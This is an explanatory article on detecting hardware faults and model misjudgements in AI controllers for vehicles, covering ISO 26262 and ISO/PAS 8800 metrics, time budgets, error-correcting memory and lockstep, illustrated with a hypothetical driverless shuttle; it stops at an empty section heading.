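# Detecting faults in AI controllers at runtime and warning a supervising controller

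## What can go wrong in an AI controller, and what functional safety asks for

An AI controller is a control system whose commands depend on a learned model, usually a neural network. A neural network is a long calculation with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, that a training procedure sets from examples. AI controllers drive cars and industrial trucks and fly drones, and engineers have studied them for railway interlocking and aircraft collision avoidance. Because a wrong command in any of these settings can kill someone, designers often pair the AI controller with a supervising controller, a separate, simpler device that receives warnings about the AI controller and can limit, replace or stop it.

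That arrangement protects people only if, when something goes wrong, a check detects it, a warning reaches the supervising controller, and the supervising controller acts before the machine hurts someone. The discipline behind these steps, functional safety, is decades older than the use of neural networks in vehicles. *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report from the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC), defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on safety-related electronics and software, and other risk-reduction measures, working correctly.

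### The control loop

The controller works in a loop. Sensors measure the surroundings, software converts the measurements into arrays of numbers, and the model computes an output from them. Actuators such as steering motors and brakes turn the output into movement, which changes what the sensors measure next. If a mistake goes undetected, the machine soon acts on it.

The later stages use the example of a hypothetical driverless shuttle that carries passengers through a town at 50 km/h. Its neural network takes in camera pictures and laser distance measurements and issues a trajectory (a planned path with a speed at each point) every 50 milliseconds. The shuttle travels about 70 cm between one trajectory and the next. The network runs on a fast processor. The supervising controller is a safety microcontroller, a small separate computer with no neural network on it. The fallback controller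 drives the machine once the supervising controller has overruled the AI controller. In the shuttle, it is a simple braking controller that can stop the vehicle without the network.

### From fault to failure

Safety engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures because a check can be placed at any point between them. A fault is a defect, an error is the wrong internal state that the defect causes, and a failure is the loss of the required function.

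A weight in the shuttle's network has the value 0.5. The common 32-bit number format stores it as one sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 fraction bits. The exponent bits hold 126, which stands for 2 to the power of 126 − 127, or one half. If a particle of cosmic radiation strikes the memory and flips the highest exponent bit, the exponent becomes 254 and the weight becomes 2 to the power of 127, about 1.7 × 10³⁸. The corrupted memory cell is the fault. The error arises when the network reads that weight and its layers fill with absurd values. The failure occurs if the resulting trajectory runs over the kerb or contains no valid numbers, because the shuttle has then lost the function of keeping to its lane.

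Many faults don't affect how the controller behaves. If the particle had hit the lowest fraction bit instead, the weight would have changed by about 0.00000006 and the shuttle would have driven on as before. The difficult faults fall between these two extremes. They produce a wrong but believable result, and no component reports an error. Engineers call this silent data corruption.

An integrity failure is a state in which data, a computation or a model's output is no longer reliable, whether or not anything is physically broken. Suppose a software queue in the shuttle backs up, and the network receives a camera image that is two seconds old. The hardware works and the calculations are correct, but the resulting trajectory fits where the shuttle was 28 metres earlier. The supervising controller needs a warning about this as much as about a failed memory cell.

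### Three causes that need different checks

Random hardware faults come from radiation, ageing, heat or a marginal supply voltage. They affect individual parts at unpredictable times, but engineers can estimate their rate. Two identical chips will rarely have the same random fault at the same time, so running a calculation twice and comparing the results is a good way to detect these faults.

That kind of comparison cannot detect a systematic fault, which is a mistake in the design, the software or the manufacturing process. ISO/IEC defines a systematic failure as one that follows deterministically from its cause and can be removed only by changing the design, the process, the operating procedures or the documentation. The shuttle's overloaded queue is an example, because two computers running the same software under the same load will both deliver the same stale picture. The defences are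 disciplined development, a second version built differently, or a check on an independent property such as the age of the picture.

The remaining cause is specific to learned models, whose output can be wrong even when the hardware is sound and the software does what its programmers intended. Suppose the shuttle's training data included no one lying on a snow-covered road, and the network treats the path as clear when someone is lying there. A second chip running the same network would produce the same error, and memory checks, checksums and clocks would detect no fault. ISO/IEC traces the problem to the data, since a model is only as good as the information used to derive it and gaps in the training data become errors in the model. More data does not automatically help, because further training on the most common conditions can make the model worse at handling rare but real ones. Each update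 also moves the model's behaviour away from what engineers tested.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) calls these problems "output insufficiencies" and lists them beside systematic errors and random hardware errors. They could reasonably be classed as systematic faults, with the training data as the defective design. But a programmer can trace a bug to the lines of code that depart from the specification, while a pedestrian detector has no full specification, because nobody has written down, pixel by pixel, what a person looks like.

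Many deployed neural networks are deterministic, meaning that the same inputs give the same outputs. *Artificial Intelligence for Safety-Critical Systems in Industrial and Transportation Domains*, by Perez-Cerrolaza, Abella and colleagues, points out that a network can be deterministic once training is over, and that chance enters through the training and the data. Given the same input, the shuttle's network will miss the person in the snow every time. A trade-press article, Embedded Computing Design's *ISO 8800 Is Coming to Your Next Platform Program* (2026), therefore gets the reason for the difficulty slightly wrong when it argues that machine learning breaks older automotive practice's assumption of deterministic software. The article is more accurate in observing that nobody programmed the behaviour explicitly and that there is no source code to audit in the usual sense.

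### What functional safety demands

Functional safety work starts before anyone designs a check. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2011, since replaced) lists the first steps for a vehicle: define the item under study, analyse its hazards and assess their risks, then write a functional safety concept. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk combines the probability of that harm with its severity. For the shuttle, one hazard is a trajectory that leaves the lane at speed.

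The engineers derive a safety goal from each serious hazard. A safety goal is a top-level requirement that does not specify a technical solution. For example, one goal might be that the shuttle must not follow a trajectory that leaves the drivable lane. This goal applies regardless of which of the three causes produced the bad trajectory.

Engineers then assign the goal an integrity level, which sets how rigorous the safety measures must be. Road vehicles use the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which runs from A (lowest) to D (highest). Engineers rate a hazardous event on how badly it could injure people, how often the vehicle is in a situation where it could occur, and how well the people involved could avoid the harm. The highest rating on all three scales gives ASIL D, and each step down on one scale generally lowers the level by one. Below A, ordinary quality management is enough.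 The shuttle's ratings point to ASIL D because leaving the lane at 50 km/h beside a pavement could kill someone, the shuttle drives beside pavements all day, and it has no driver to take the wheel.

Other industries use different safety scales. General industrial practice uses Safety Integrity Levels (SIL) from 1 to 4, and aviation uses Design Assurance Levels, of which A is the strictest. For the top levels, SIL 4 and level A, Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues give a probability of dangerous failure of around 10⁻⁹ per hour of operation, or about one failure in 114,000 years of continuous operation. They contrast this with the 99% accuracy that counts as excellent for AI in general use.

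The two figures have different units, but we can compare them using the shuttle, whose network issues 72,000 trajectories an hour. If 1% were wrong, the network would issue 720 wrong trajectories an hour. Most would do no harm, since a better one follows 50 milliseconds later, but harmless mistakes are unlikely to account for a gap of nearly twelve orders of magnitude. This gap is the practical reason for a supervising controller. Engineers know how to develop a small microcontroller program to a high integrity level, but they have no generally accepted way to do the same for a large network.

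Finally, the engineers must name a safe state, an operating state without unreasonable risk. In ISO/IEC's terms, a safety function is whatever achieves or maintains that state when a particular hazardous event threatens. Many industrial machines can be made safe by cutting the power, but an aircraft in flight has no comparable option. The shuttle is an intermediate case. Its safe state is to stand still off the carriageway, and it needs working brakes, and probably steering, to get there. A fail-safe system stops safely after a fault, whereas a fail-operational system keeps working, perhaps with reduced ability, until it can stop. The shuttle has to be fail-operational for at least a few seconds.

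### Which standard covers which cause

None of the established standards covers the whole problem, largely because they were written to address different causes. IEC 61508 is the general standard for safety-related electronics and software, and sectors such as machinery, railways and road vehicles have derived their own standards from it. Aviation standards do not take IEC 61508 as a reference, according to Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues. ISO 26262, the version for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise from malfunctioning behaviour, according to ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1*. ISO (2011) expressly excluded nominal performance, meaning how well a system does its job when nothing has malfunctioned.

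A network that overlooks a person in the snow has not malfunctioned in that sense. ISO 21448 covers such cases for road vehicles under the name "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). It addresses hazards that arise because the function as designed is not good enough for the situation, or because its specification missed something. ISO/PAS 8800 brings the causes of hazards together for AI elements in vehicles. The final draft that ISO put to a vote in August 2024 has clauses on root cause classes, the chain from cause to effect, and how to apply ISO 26262 when developing an AI system, so an engineer uses it alongside ISO 26262.

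| Document | Field | Random hardware faults | Systematic faults | Wrong output from a working model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Industry in general | Yes | Yes | No |
| ISO 26262 | Road vehicles | Yes | Yes | No |
| ISO 21448 | Road vehicles | No | Gaps in the specification | Yes |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | AI in any sector | Guidance | Guidance | Guidance |

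ISO/IEC TR 5469, the technical report that supplied the definitions above, gives guidance but sets no requirements. It distinguishes three uses of AI: inside a safety function, in equipment guarded by conventional safety functions, and as a tool for designing safety functions. The shuttle is an example of the second use, and the report also describes architectures for this kind of supervision.

### Standards under revision

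Nearly all of these documents are changing, but as of October 2026 engineers still work from the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, the 2018 edition of ISO 26262, and the 2024 texts of ISO/PAS 8800 and TR 5469.

The third edition of IEC 61508 is the furthest along. Voting on the new Part 1 closes on 13 November 2026, according to IEC's catalogue entry for *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), and The 61508 Association expects the edition in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). Part 1 clarifies where AI stands in the scope, as a class of software technology, and otherwise refers readers to outside guidance. The new Part 2, on hardware, may matter more for runtime detection because IEC has added requirements on diagnostic functions and on common cause failures, in which one event disables several parts at once.

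The third edition of ISO 26262 is at an earlier stage. Comments on a working draft of its Part 1 closed on 3 March 2026. In *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), the testing company UL told readers not to expect publication before 2027, but that forecast is more than two years old and may now be optimistic.

ISO/PAS 8800 is a Publicly Available Specification (PAS), which is quicker to produce and more provisional than a full International Standard. ISO marked it for revision in February 2026, little more than a year after publishing it, and abandoned two projects that would have revised it as another PAS. On 7 October 2026 it registered two projects for full standards. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* covers definitions and concepts, and ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* covers general requirements. Their scope refers only to "AI errors", where the 2024 text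 named three causes, and it won't be clear whether the new standards keep that distinction until the drafts are available. A separate report with worked examples is also in preparation. DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*, a project entry from the German standards institute, gives its start as June 2026.

Outside the car industry, the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series is meant to turn the guidance of TR 5469 into requirements. According to the project summary in DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the series keeps the same three uses of AI, and engineers are to apply it together with the functional safety standards of their own field. Voting on a committee draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which gives examples of application, closed on 11 April 2026. The entries for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and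 AI systems — Part 1*, which contains the requirements, and ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 2*, which contains the guidance, record only that both became projects on 6 May 2024, though their drafts have probably advanced since.

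## How quickly and how completely faults must be detected

A check added to the shuttle today must be fast enough for the supervising controller to act before anyone gets hurt, and it must catch nearly all dangerous faults. ISO 26262 defines both requirements and gives numbers for the share of faults that must be caught.

### The time limit

The fault-tolerant time interval is the shortest time from a fault to a hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts. A safety mechanism is a technical measure that detects a fault or controls its effect. The current ISO 26262 vocabulary (ISO, 2018) defines the interval for the vehicle function as a whole and takes the minimum over all the hazardous events that could follow. The interval depends on the situation as well as the fault, since a defective brake may do no harm until someone brakes.

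A bad trajectory might take several seconds to become dangerous on a wide, empty road, but far less beside a pavement, so the time limit is based on driving beside a pavement. The example assumes a limit of 500 milliseconds, in which the shuttle travels about 7 metres at 50 km/h. A real project would have to establish this limit by analysis, simulation and vehicle tests.

Detection and reaction both have to fit within that interval. The detection time runs from the fault to the moment a safety mechanism detects it. The reaction time runs from there until the vehicle reaches a safe state or a temporary mode called emergency operation. The rule is:

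detection time + reaction time < fault-tolerant time interval

### The shuttle's time budget

The shuttle runs one check per trajectory, every 50 ms. A fault can occur just after a check, so the first failing check may come up to 50 ms later. If the designers require further failing checks to confirm the fault, each one adds 50 ms. The warning then takes 10 ms to reach the supervising controller, the decision takes 20 ms, and the brakes take 200 ms to respond. For *n* failing checks in a row, the worst-case total is 50*n* + 230 ms.

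| Failing checks in a row | Detection | Signal, decision and brakes | Total | Within 500 ms? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 ms | 230 ms | 280 ms | Yes |
| 3 | 150 ms | 230 ms | 380 ms | Yes |
| 5 | 250 ms | 230 ms | 480 ms | Yes |
| 6 | 300 ms | 230 ms | 530 ms | No |

Designers want confirming checks because a single failed check may be a passing glitch, and an emergency stop in traffic is itself risky. Five checks meet the limit but leave only 20 ms to spare, which one late message could use up. Three leave 120 ms and look like the better choice. The formula holds only if the check keeps failing once the fault occurs. An intermittent fault can reset the count, making the worst case longer than the table shows.

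A thorough check can still be too slow. Suppose a memory test checks all the network's weights once every two seconds. It would find the corrupted weight from the earlier example, but on average one second after the particle struck, which is twice the limit. ISO counts a fault as detected only if a safety mechanism finds it within a prescribed time, so the memory test contributes almost nothing for this hazard.

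Designers also have to divide the 500 ms among the parts. Lindland (2023), in *An Overview of ISO 26262 Road Vehicle Functional Safety (Part 2)*, describes how they allocate the total to a series of hardware and software functions. The contract with the supplier of the shuttle's AI computer would therefore state only the computer's share of the 500 ms. With three checks in a row, it would require the computer to detect a fault within 150 ms.

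The layout of the electronics also affects the time budget. *Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* (2024) notes that handling computing and signals in one central computer can reduce delays, but makes that computer a single point of failure unless the designers add redundancy. Moving the supervising controller onto the AI computer's chip might save most of the 10 ms budgeted for signalling, but it would be a poor trade-off for the shuttle because one failed power supply could then disable both the network and its supervisor.

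### When the vehicle cannot reach a safe state in time

After 380 ms the brakes have responded, but the shuttle is still moving at close to 50 km/h. At a firm deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, it needs another 2.8 seconds and 19 metres to stop, and it may stop in a traffic lane. It has no way to reach its safe state within 500 ms.

ISO 26262 deals with this through emergency operation, a mode that keeps the vehicle safe after it reacts to a fault and until it reaches a safe state. Within the 500 ms, the shuttle only has to enter emergency operation, with the fallback controller in charge and the brakes working. The engineers then set a second limit, the emergency operation tolerance time interval, for how long the vehicle may stay in this mode without unreasonable risk.

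Emergency operation leaves the shuttle with no further backup, but it is acceptable because it is short. If the fallback controller and its brakes have one dangerous failure per million hours, the chance of one during a three-second stop is less than one in a billion, compared with one in a million during an hour's drive back to the depot.

Lindland describes a design that extends this time. His highly automated vehicle has two independent paths from the sensors to the controls, and when one fails, the other stops the vehicle off the driving surface. He argues that with a third path of ordinary automotive quality, reserved for emergency stops, the vehicle could continue to its destination on the remaining main path. The argument depends on the third path being independent, and the engineers would still have to justify a maximum trip duration.

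### Failure rates and diagnostic coverage

How completely faults must be detected depends partly on how often the hardware fails. Engineers measure the failure rate of electronic parts in FIT (failures in time), the number of failures per billion hours of operation. One billion divided by the FIT figure gives the mean time between failures in hours, according to a glossary in Semiconductor Engineering's *ISO 26262*. A computer with 1,000 FIT fails on average once in a million hours, or 114 years of continuous operation. But a fleet of 1,000 shuttles, each running one such computer 16 hours a day, accumulates 5.8 million hours a year, so its operator should expect about six failures annually.

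The calculation treats the failure rate as constant over a part's life. *SISSA* (2024), a study of fault monitoring on in-vehicle networks, instead considers the "bathtub curve", in which parts fail often when new, rarely in mid-life and often again when worn out. A constant rate approximates the flat middle of the curve fairly well, but it is probably too low for a fleet that stays in service past its design life.

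Engineers have to estimate the rates. The hardware part of ISO 26262 (ISO, 2018) lets them use recognised industry handbooks, statistics on parts returned from the field, or expert judgement under criteria fixed in advance. ISO regards the handbook values as generally conservative. A new AI chip may have no usable history, and engineers then have to compensate in another way. If they do so only by adding safety mechanisms, the mechanisms must cover that one chip to the level ISO would otherwise require for the whole vehicle function.

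Diagnostic coverage is the share of a part's dangerous failure rate that its safety mechanisms detect or control. Engineers estimate it by analysis and can test the estimate by injecting faults on purpose. The rest gets through:

residual failure rate = dangerous failure rate × (1 − diagnostic coverage)

Suppose the shuttle's AI computer has 1,000 FIT of dangerous faults and its safety mechanisms cover 99% of them. The residual failure rate is then 10 FIT.

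### The hardware metrics

ISO 26262 judges the hardware by two ratios and one hourly rate. The ratios depend on how a random fault can lead to harm:

- A single-point fault is a dangerous fault in a part that has no safety mechanism.
- A residual fault is a dangerous fault that slips past the safety mechanism the part does have.
- A latent fault does no harm alone, but it goes unnoticed and lets a later fault cause harm.

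Let *T* be the total failure rate of the safety-related hardware, and *S*, *R* and *L* the rates of single-point, residual and latent faults. Then:

single-point fault metric = 1 − (*S* + *R*) / *T*

latent-fault metric = 1 − *L* / (*T* − *S* − *R*)

Engineers get the values for these formulas from a failure modes, effects and diagnostic analysis, which examines the hardware part by part. *ACCESS* (2024), which presents software tools for building safety cases, describes the inputs: the ways each part can fail, how its failure rate divides among them, and the safety mechanisms that deal with them. The tools recalculate the single-point fault metric whenever someone changes the analysis, which is useful because a late change of chip can lower the metric below its target.

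The hourly rate is called the probabilistic metric for random hardware failures. It is the average rate at which random hardware faults, alone or in plausible combinations of two, violate a safety goal. Tyagi, Jeyapaul and colleagues (2024) give the limits as 10 FIT for ASIL D and 100 FIT for ASIL B and C in *Characterizing Soft-Error Resiliency in Arm's Ethos-U55 Embedded Machine Learning Accelerator*.

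| | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-point fault metric | at least 90% | at least 97% | at least 99% |
| Latent-fault metric | at least 60% | at least 80% | at least 90% |
| Hourly failure target | below 100 FIT | below 100 FIT | below 10 FIT |

The ASIL B figures and the ASIL C latent-fault figure are recommendations, and ASIL A has no targets. Engineers may also derive the two ratios from a similar, trusted design. For the hourly target, ISO allows them to assess each possible cause of a violation separately instead.

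With 1,000 FIT in total, 10 FIT of residual faults and no single-point faults, the shuttle's AI computer has a single-point fault metric of 1 − 10/1,000, or 99%, which is enough for ASIL D. The hourly target is much harder to meet, because the combined rate of all faults that could violate the safety goal must be below 10 FIT. The computer alone reaches 10 FIT, so it misses the target even before the cameras, laser scanners, supervising controller, steering and brakes are counted. To hold the computer to 2 FIT, the designers would need 99.8% coverage or hardware that fails less often.

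A design can pass on the ratio and fail on the hourly rate, or the reverse. A computer with 10,000 FIT and 99% coverage has the same ratio but leaves 100 FIT uncovered, ten times the hourly limit. A small controller with 50 FIT and 85% coverage leaves only 7.5 FIT uncovered, but its 85% ratio is below even the ASIL B value. The ratio is useful because failure rates are uncertain. If the true rates are all twice the handbook values, the hourly figure doubles but the ratio doesn't change.

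The hourly target still applies when designers divide a safety requirement between two parts. ISO 26262 allows them to divide an ASIL D requirement this way and develop each part to a lower level if the parts are sufficiently independent, which is how Lindland builds his two paths. But the standard doesn't relax its requirements on random hardware failures. Adding a supervising controller may let the shuttle's designers develop each part less rigorously, but the combined failure rate must still stay below 10 FIT.

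The share left for a single component can be small. Tyagi and colleagues simulated the circuits of Arm's Ethos-U55, a small commercial processor for neural networks. They injected more than two million faults for each of three networks and counted how often the final answer was wrong without any crash. Because such a processor is only part of a larger chip, they allotted it a share of the 10 FIT proportional to its area. All four versions of the processor met the ASIL B and C limits but not the ASIL D limit. Protecting only the most sensitive circuits brought the processor within that limit and added 38% to its area, compared with 100% for duplicating everything.

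It isn't clear how narrowly the unprotected versions missed. The paper gives the rate of silent data corruption as below 0.1 × 10⁻¹⁵ per inference (one run of the network) in one passage and as at or above that value in another. Its FIT limits are also ten times lower than its area fractions imply. The reported gain from selective protection is therefore more reliable than the reported size of the original shortfall.

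### Latent faults

Latent faults are usually in the protection mechanisms. For example, the line that carries the warning to the supervising controller may stick at "no fault". The shuttle still drives normally, and with no driver on board, nobody notices. If a particle corrupts a weight months later, the check detects the error, but the warning never reaches the supervising controller.

The stuck line is harmless until another fault occurs, so it can go undetected for far longer than 500 ms. The acceptable time depends on how likely the two faults are to coincide. Suppose the check and its warning line together have a failure rate of 100 FIT and the shuttle runs for 50,000 hours in its life. If nobody ever tests them, the chance that they have failed rises to 0.5% by the end of that life and averages 0.25% over it. Of the 990 FIT that the check should catch, 0.25% would then be missed, which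 adds about 2.5 FIT, a quarter of the hourly target. A complete test every morning limits the exposure to one 16-hour day and reduces the contribution to less than 0.001 FIT.

The latent-fault metric would not have exposed the missing test. The computer and the check have a combined failure rate of 1,100 FIT, of which 10 are residual and 100 latent, so the metric is 1 − 100/1,090, or 90.8%. This meets the ASIL D target even though nobody ever tests the check, because the computer accounts for most of the total failure rate. ISO warns more generally that a design can meet its targets thanks to wires, fuses and connectors, which fail often, while engineers disregard parts that fail less often. The remedy is to set separate targets for each kind of hardware.

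### Why these metrics say nothing about a model's misjudgements

All of these figures describe random hardware failures. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 10* (2018), a guide to the rest of the standard, explains that the probabilistic targets apply to such failures, while an ASIL mainly concerns systematic safety. Even for conventional software, engineers have no agreed failure rate to put into the formulas.

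A model's misjudgements fit the formulas even less well. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) points out that hardware techniques depend on measured random failures of parts whose functions are well understood. It argues that applying them to machine learning brings all the difficulties of applying them to software, and more. A memory cell in the shuttle fails at roughly the same rate on every street, but the network's error rate depends on the route and the season as much as on the network itself. If the network overlooks people lying in snow, for example, the rate of that error might be zero in July and alarmingly high in January.

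Coverage is similarly hard to establish. To claim that a monitor catches 99% of dangerous misjudgements, engineers would need to know what the misjudgements are and how often each occurs on the road. They can list a microchip's failure modes and look up the rates, but for a pedestrian detector they can only measure how many mistakes the monitor catches on a particular set of test pictures. The result may not hold for other pictures.

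The hardware metrics therefore don't change when the model gets worse. If the operator installed a badly trained network on the shuttle's computer, the single-point fault metric would still be 99%.

The time limit is more useful when the model misjudges a situation. ISO formally ties the fault-tolerant time interval to malfunctions, and nothing breaks at a particular moment in a misjudgement, but engineers can reasonably measure the interval from the first unsafe trajectory instead. The vehicle would reach the kerb just as soon whatever caused that trajectory, so they can require a monitor of the model's output to meet the same 500 ms.

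### What ISO/PAS 8800 offers instead

For misjudgements, ISO/PAS 8800 has no equivalent of the ASIL table. In the final draft, ISO explains that the uses of AI vary too widely, and the technology changes too fast, for a standard to set detailed requirements that would achieve an acceptably low risk. Each project has to build its own assurance argument, a structured case, backed by evidence, that its AI system is safe enough for its intended use. The draft covers how to derive safety requirements for a model, choose and check its data, test it, analyse its weaknesses and monitor it in operation. It also discusses what numerical targets and qualitative arguments can each contribute.

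This leaves AI components without the firm numerical limits that hardware has. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), hardware failure rates must comply with the limits for the relevant ASIL, but ISO/PAS 8800 does not vary its methods with the integrity level. An engineer working on an ASIL D function therefore gets the same list of methods as one working on an ASIL B function, and has to argue how much of it is enough.

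Hawkins (2025) derives requirements for a network that detects stop signs in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, a worked example from the British standards body BSI. He assumes that other work deals with hardware faults. He uses the number of stop signs that the vehicle may miss per 1,000 miles and the vehicle's braking distance to derive a requirement that the network detect a stop sign in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres. The network must also place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position, and further requirements limit false detections.

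Hawkins then turns these into a testable target, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score combines how many signs the network finds, how many of its detections are right and how accurately it locates them. The network must meet the target across specified ranges of rain, fog, glare, lighting, damage and obstruction. In tests with artificial haze, the chosen model met it up to a haze level of 0.5, so the engineers know roughly where performance stops being adequate, which a single average over all weather would not show.

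To compare the per-frame figure of 95% with the permitted misses per 1,000 miles, the engineers also need evidence of how the misses cluster. At 50 km/h and 20 frames a second, a vehicle covers the last 80 metres to a sign in about 115 frames. Successive frames show nearly the same scene, so a network that misses a faded sign in one frame will probably miss it in the next. A score of 95% could therefore come from a network that detects 19 signs out of 20 in every frame and never detects the twentieth. If each frame instead carried an independent 5% chance of a miss, the network would practically never miss a sign in all 115 frames.

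## Detecting corrupted computation in the hardware that runs the model

Of the three causes of wrong commands, only random hardware faults have numerical targets in ISO 26262, and the checks for them are also the most mature. Many of these faults are soft errors, in which a cosmic particle or a dip in the supply voltage flips a stored bit or briefly disturbs a signal but leaves the chip undamaged. Others are permanent, such as a transistor that always outputs 0. Some checks detect only soft errors or only permanent faults, and each check covers only part of the path from the memory to the steering.

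### From a flipped bit to a wrong trajectory

The corrupted weight in the earlier example went from 0.5 to about 1.7 × 10³⁸ because the particle hit its highest exponent bit. Most other flips do far less:

| Flipped bit of 0.5 | New value |
|---|---|
| Sign | −0.5 |
| Highest exponent bit | 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| Second-highest exponent bit | 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1.0 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.75 |
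| Lowest fraction bit | 0.50000006 |

Trained networks are especially vulnerable to flips in the highest exponent bit. Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that the weights of three image classifiers cluster around zero. Any number between −2 and 2 has a 0 in its highest exponent bit, so flipping that bit makes the number enormous. The next few exponent bits are nearly always 1, and flipping one of them only shrinks the weight. When the researchers flipped a random bit of a random weight, the classifier's answer became wrong in 1.8% to 2.4% of cases. Only one flip in 32 (3.1%) hits the highest exponent bit, but those flips caused more than 99% of the wrong answers.

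Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through an activation function to produce its output, called an activation. A common activation function, ReLU, keeps positive sums unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. The fault has no effect when the input to the corrupted weight is 0, because the product is still 0. If the input is 0.2, the product is 3.4 × 10³⁷, far larger than every other term in the sum. The next layer multiplies this activation by ordinary weights of perhaps 0.01 and adds the products to the sums of many neurons, so values around 10³⁵ spread through the layer.

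Sums beyond 3.4 × 10³⁸, the largest number the format can hold, become infinity, and subtracting infinity from infinity gives a special value called "not a number". Software can test for both with little computation. But the values may stay finite, and the last layer may limit the steering angle to its permitted range. The trajectory then turns the wheels hard to one side, which is a valid command, so no component reports an error.

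How long the damage lasts depends on where the particle strikes. The software loads the weights once and reuses them, so a corrupted weight can spoil every trajectory until it is reloaded. A corrupted activation normally disappears when the network processes the next camera picture, 50 milliseconds later, but the driving software can retain its effects. *Exploiting Temporal Data Diversity for Detecting Safety-critical Faults in AV Compute Systems* (Jha, Cui and colleagues, 2022) describes how a wrong result passes from a processor register to the perception software, the planner and finally the steering and brake commands. The wrong result can also remain in the software's internal state until a restart. In one of the paper's simulated drives, a permanent fault in the graphics processor (GPU) left no visible irregularity in the throttle command because the last control stage smoothed out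 its effects.

Most low-level faults don't change a network's output. *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep-Learning Neural Networks Accelerators and Applications*, a 2025 retrospective by Li, Hari and colleagues on experiments from 2017, collects estimates of how often they do, ranging from about 0.1% to 1.6%, although the underlying studies injected faults in different ways. In the researchers' own experiments, the number format mattered more than the choice of network. One classifier went wrong after 1.62% of faults with 32-bit numbers but only 0.28% with 16-bit numbers, which have fewer exponent bits and therefore a smaller range.

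Unprotected memory can exceed the safety limit even if only 1% of its bit flips are dangerous. Suppose the shuttle's weights occupy 100 megabytes of unprotected memory, and each megabyte suffers 50 bit flips per billion hours. If 1% of the resulting 5,000 flips per billion hours lead to a dangerous trajectory, the memory contributes 50 FIT, five times the ASIL D limit for the whole function.

### Error-correcting memory

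Error-correcting memory stores check bits beside the data. Each check bit records whether a particular group of data bits contains an odd or even number of ones. When the processor reads the data, a circuit recomputes the check bits and compares the results with the stored values.

An example with four data bits and three check bits shows how this locates an error. The first check bit covers data bits 1, 2 and 4, the second covers 1, 3 and 4, and the third covers 2, 3 and 4. If data bit 3 flips, the second and third check bits no longer match, but the first still does. Only data bit 3 belongs to exactly those two groups, so the circuit flips it back.

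A common code for 32-bit words adds seven check bits, which can correct one flipped bit or detect two, but can't locate the two. *Safe-NEureka* (Tedeschi, Ghionda and colleagues, 2026) uses this code in an AI accelerator (a processor built for neural networks) intended for satellites. The check bits enlarge the memory by 22%. They also travel with the data across the chip's internal connections and protect the address, because an address error could return the wrong data even if that data is intact. A circuit called a scrubber periodically reads the memory and repairs single flips before a second occurs in the same word.

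Three bit flips in one word can escape the error-correcting code altogether. A double flip normally stops the program (Schmedding, Yang and colleagues, 2024). In the shuttle, that stop has to trigger a warning, because the stopped network issues no trajectories. *Aspis*, the same paper, also cites field data in which multi-bit faults in DDR4 main memory were as common as single-bit ones, so designers can't dismiss them as rare.

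Error-correcting memory cannot detect arithmetic errors. If a particle disturbs a multiplier and makes its product wrong, the memory stores that product with matching check bits.

### Lockstep and its cost for AI accelerators

Two processors in lockstep run the same instructions on the same data, and a comparator compares their outputs at every clock cycle. Designers often delay one processor by a cycle or two so that a voltage dip disturbs them at different points in the calculation. Lockstep detects soft errors and permanent faults almost immediately, but a mismatch doesn't show which processor is wrong. Like any comparison of identical copies, lockstep also misses design mistakes and wrong inputs.

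Lockstep requires a second processor and a comparator. This is practical for the shuttle's supervising controller because a safety microcontroller is small, but an AI accelerator consists mainly of a large array of multipliers and the circuits that feed it. Tedeschi and colleagues found that these parts took up about 86% of the satellite accelerator's area. Duplicating them nearly doubles the accelerator's size and power consumption. If the designers split the existing multipliers between two copies of the computation, the network runs at about half the speed.

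Timing is another obstacle, because both processors must reach the same state in the same cycle. A GPU may add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next, which can change the rounding slightly. Jha and colleagues argue that synchronising individual instructions adds too much overhead to be practical. They also object that strict comparison raises alarms for errors that would never have affected the driving. Each such alarm could cause the shuttle to make an unnecessary emergency stop.

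Tyagi and colleagues looked for a way to protect the Ethos-U55 with less overhead, after it failed to meet the ASIL D limit in their simulations. They assumed that error correction already protected the memories and measured how often a fault in each block of logic changed the network's answer. A block's size did not reliably predict its vulnerability. The traversal unit, which puts the data in the right order, was the most vulnerable block, though it takes up almost the same area as the activation unit, which applies functions such as ReLU. A fault in the traversal unit can send the wrong data to the multipliers, whereas the activation function or later layers often mask a fault in the activation unit.

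The researchers met the ASIL D limit by duplicating the traversal unit and the unit that decodes the weights, and by using hardened flip-flops in most other blocks. A flip-flop is a circuit that stores one bit, and a hardened one resists particle strikes. Hardening alone added about 60% to the area and narrowly missed the limit. The mixed design added 38% according to the abstract, the figure quoted earlier, but 53% according to the results section. Both figures are well below the area that full duplication would add.

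The saving may not carry over to cars. The largest version of the Ethos-U55 needed five of its six blocks duplicated, and the main AI accelerators in automated vehicles are much larger.

### Duplication on demand

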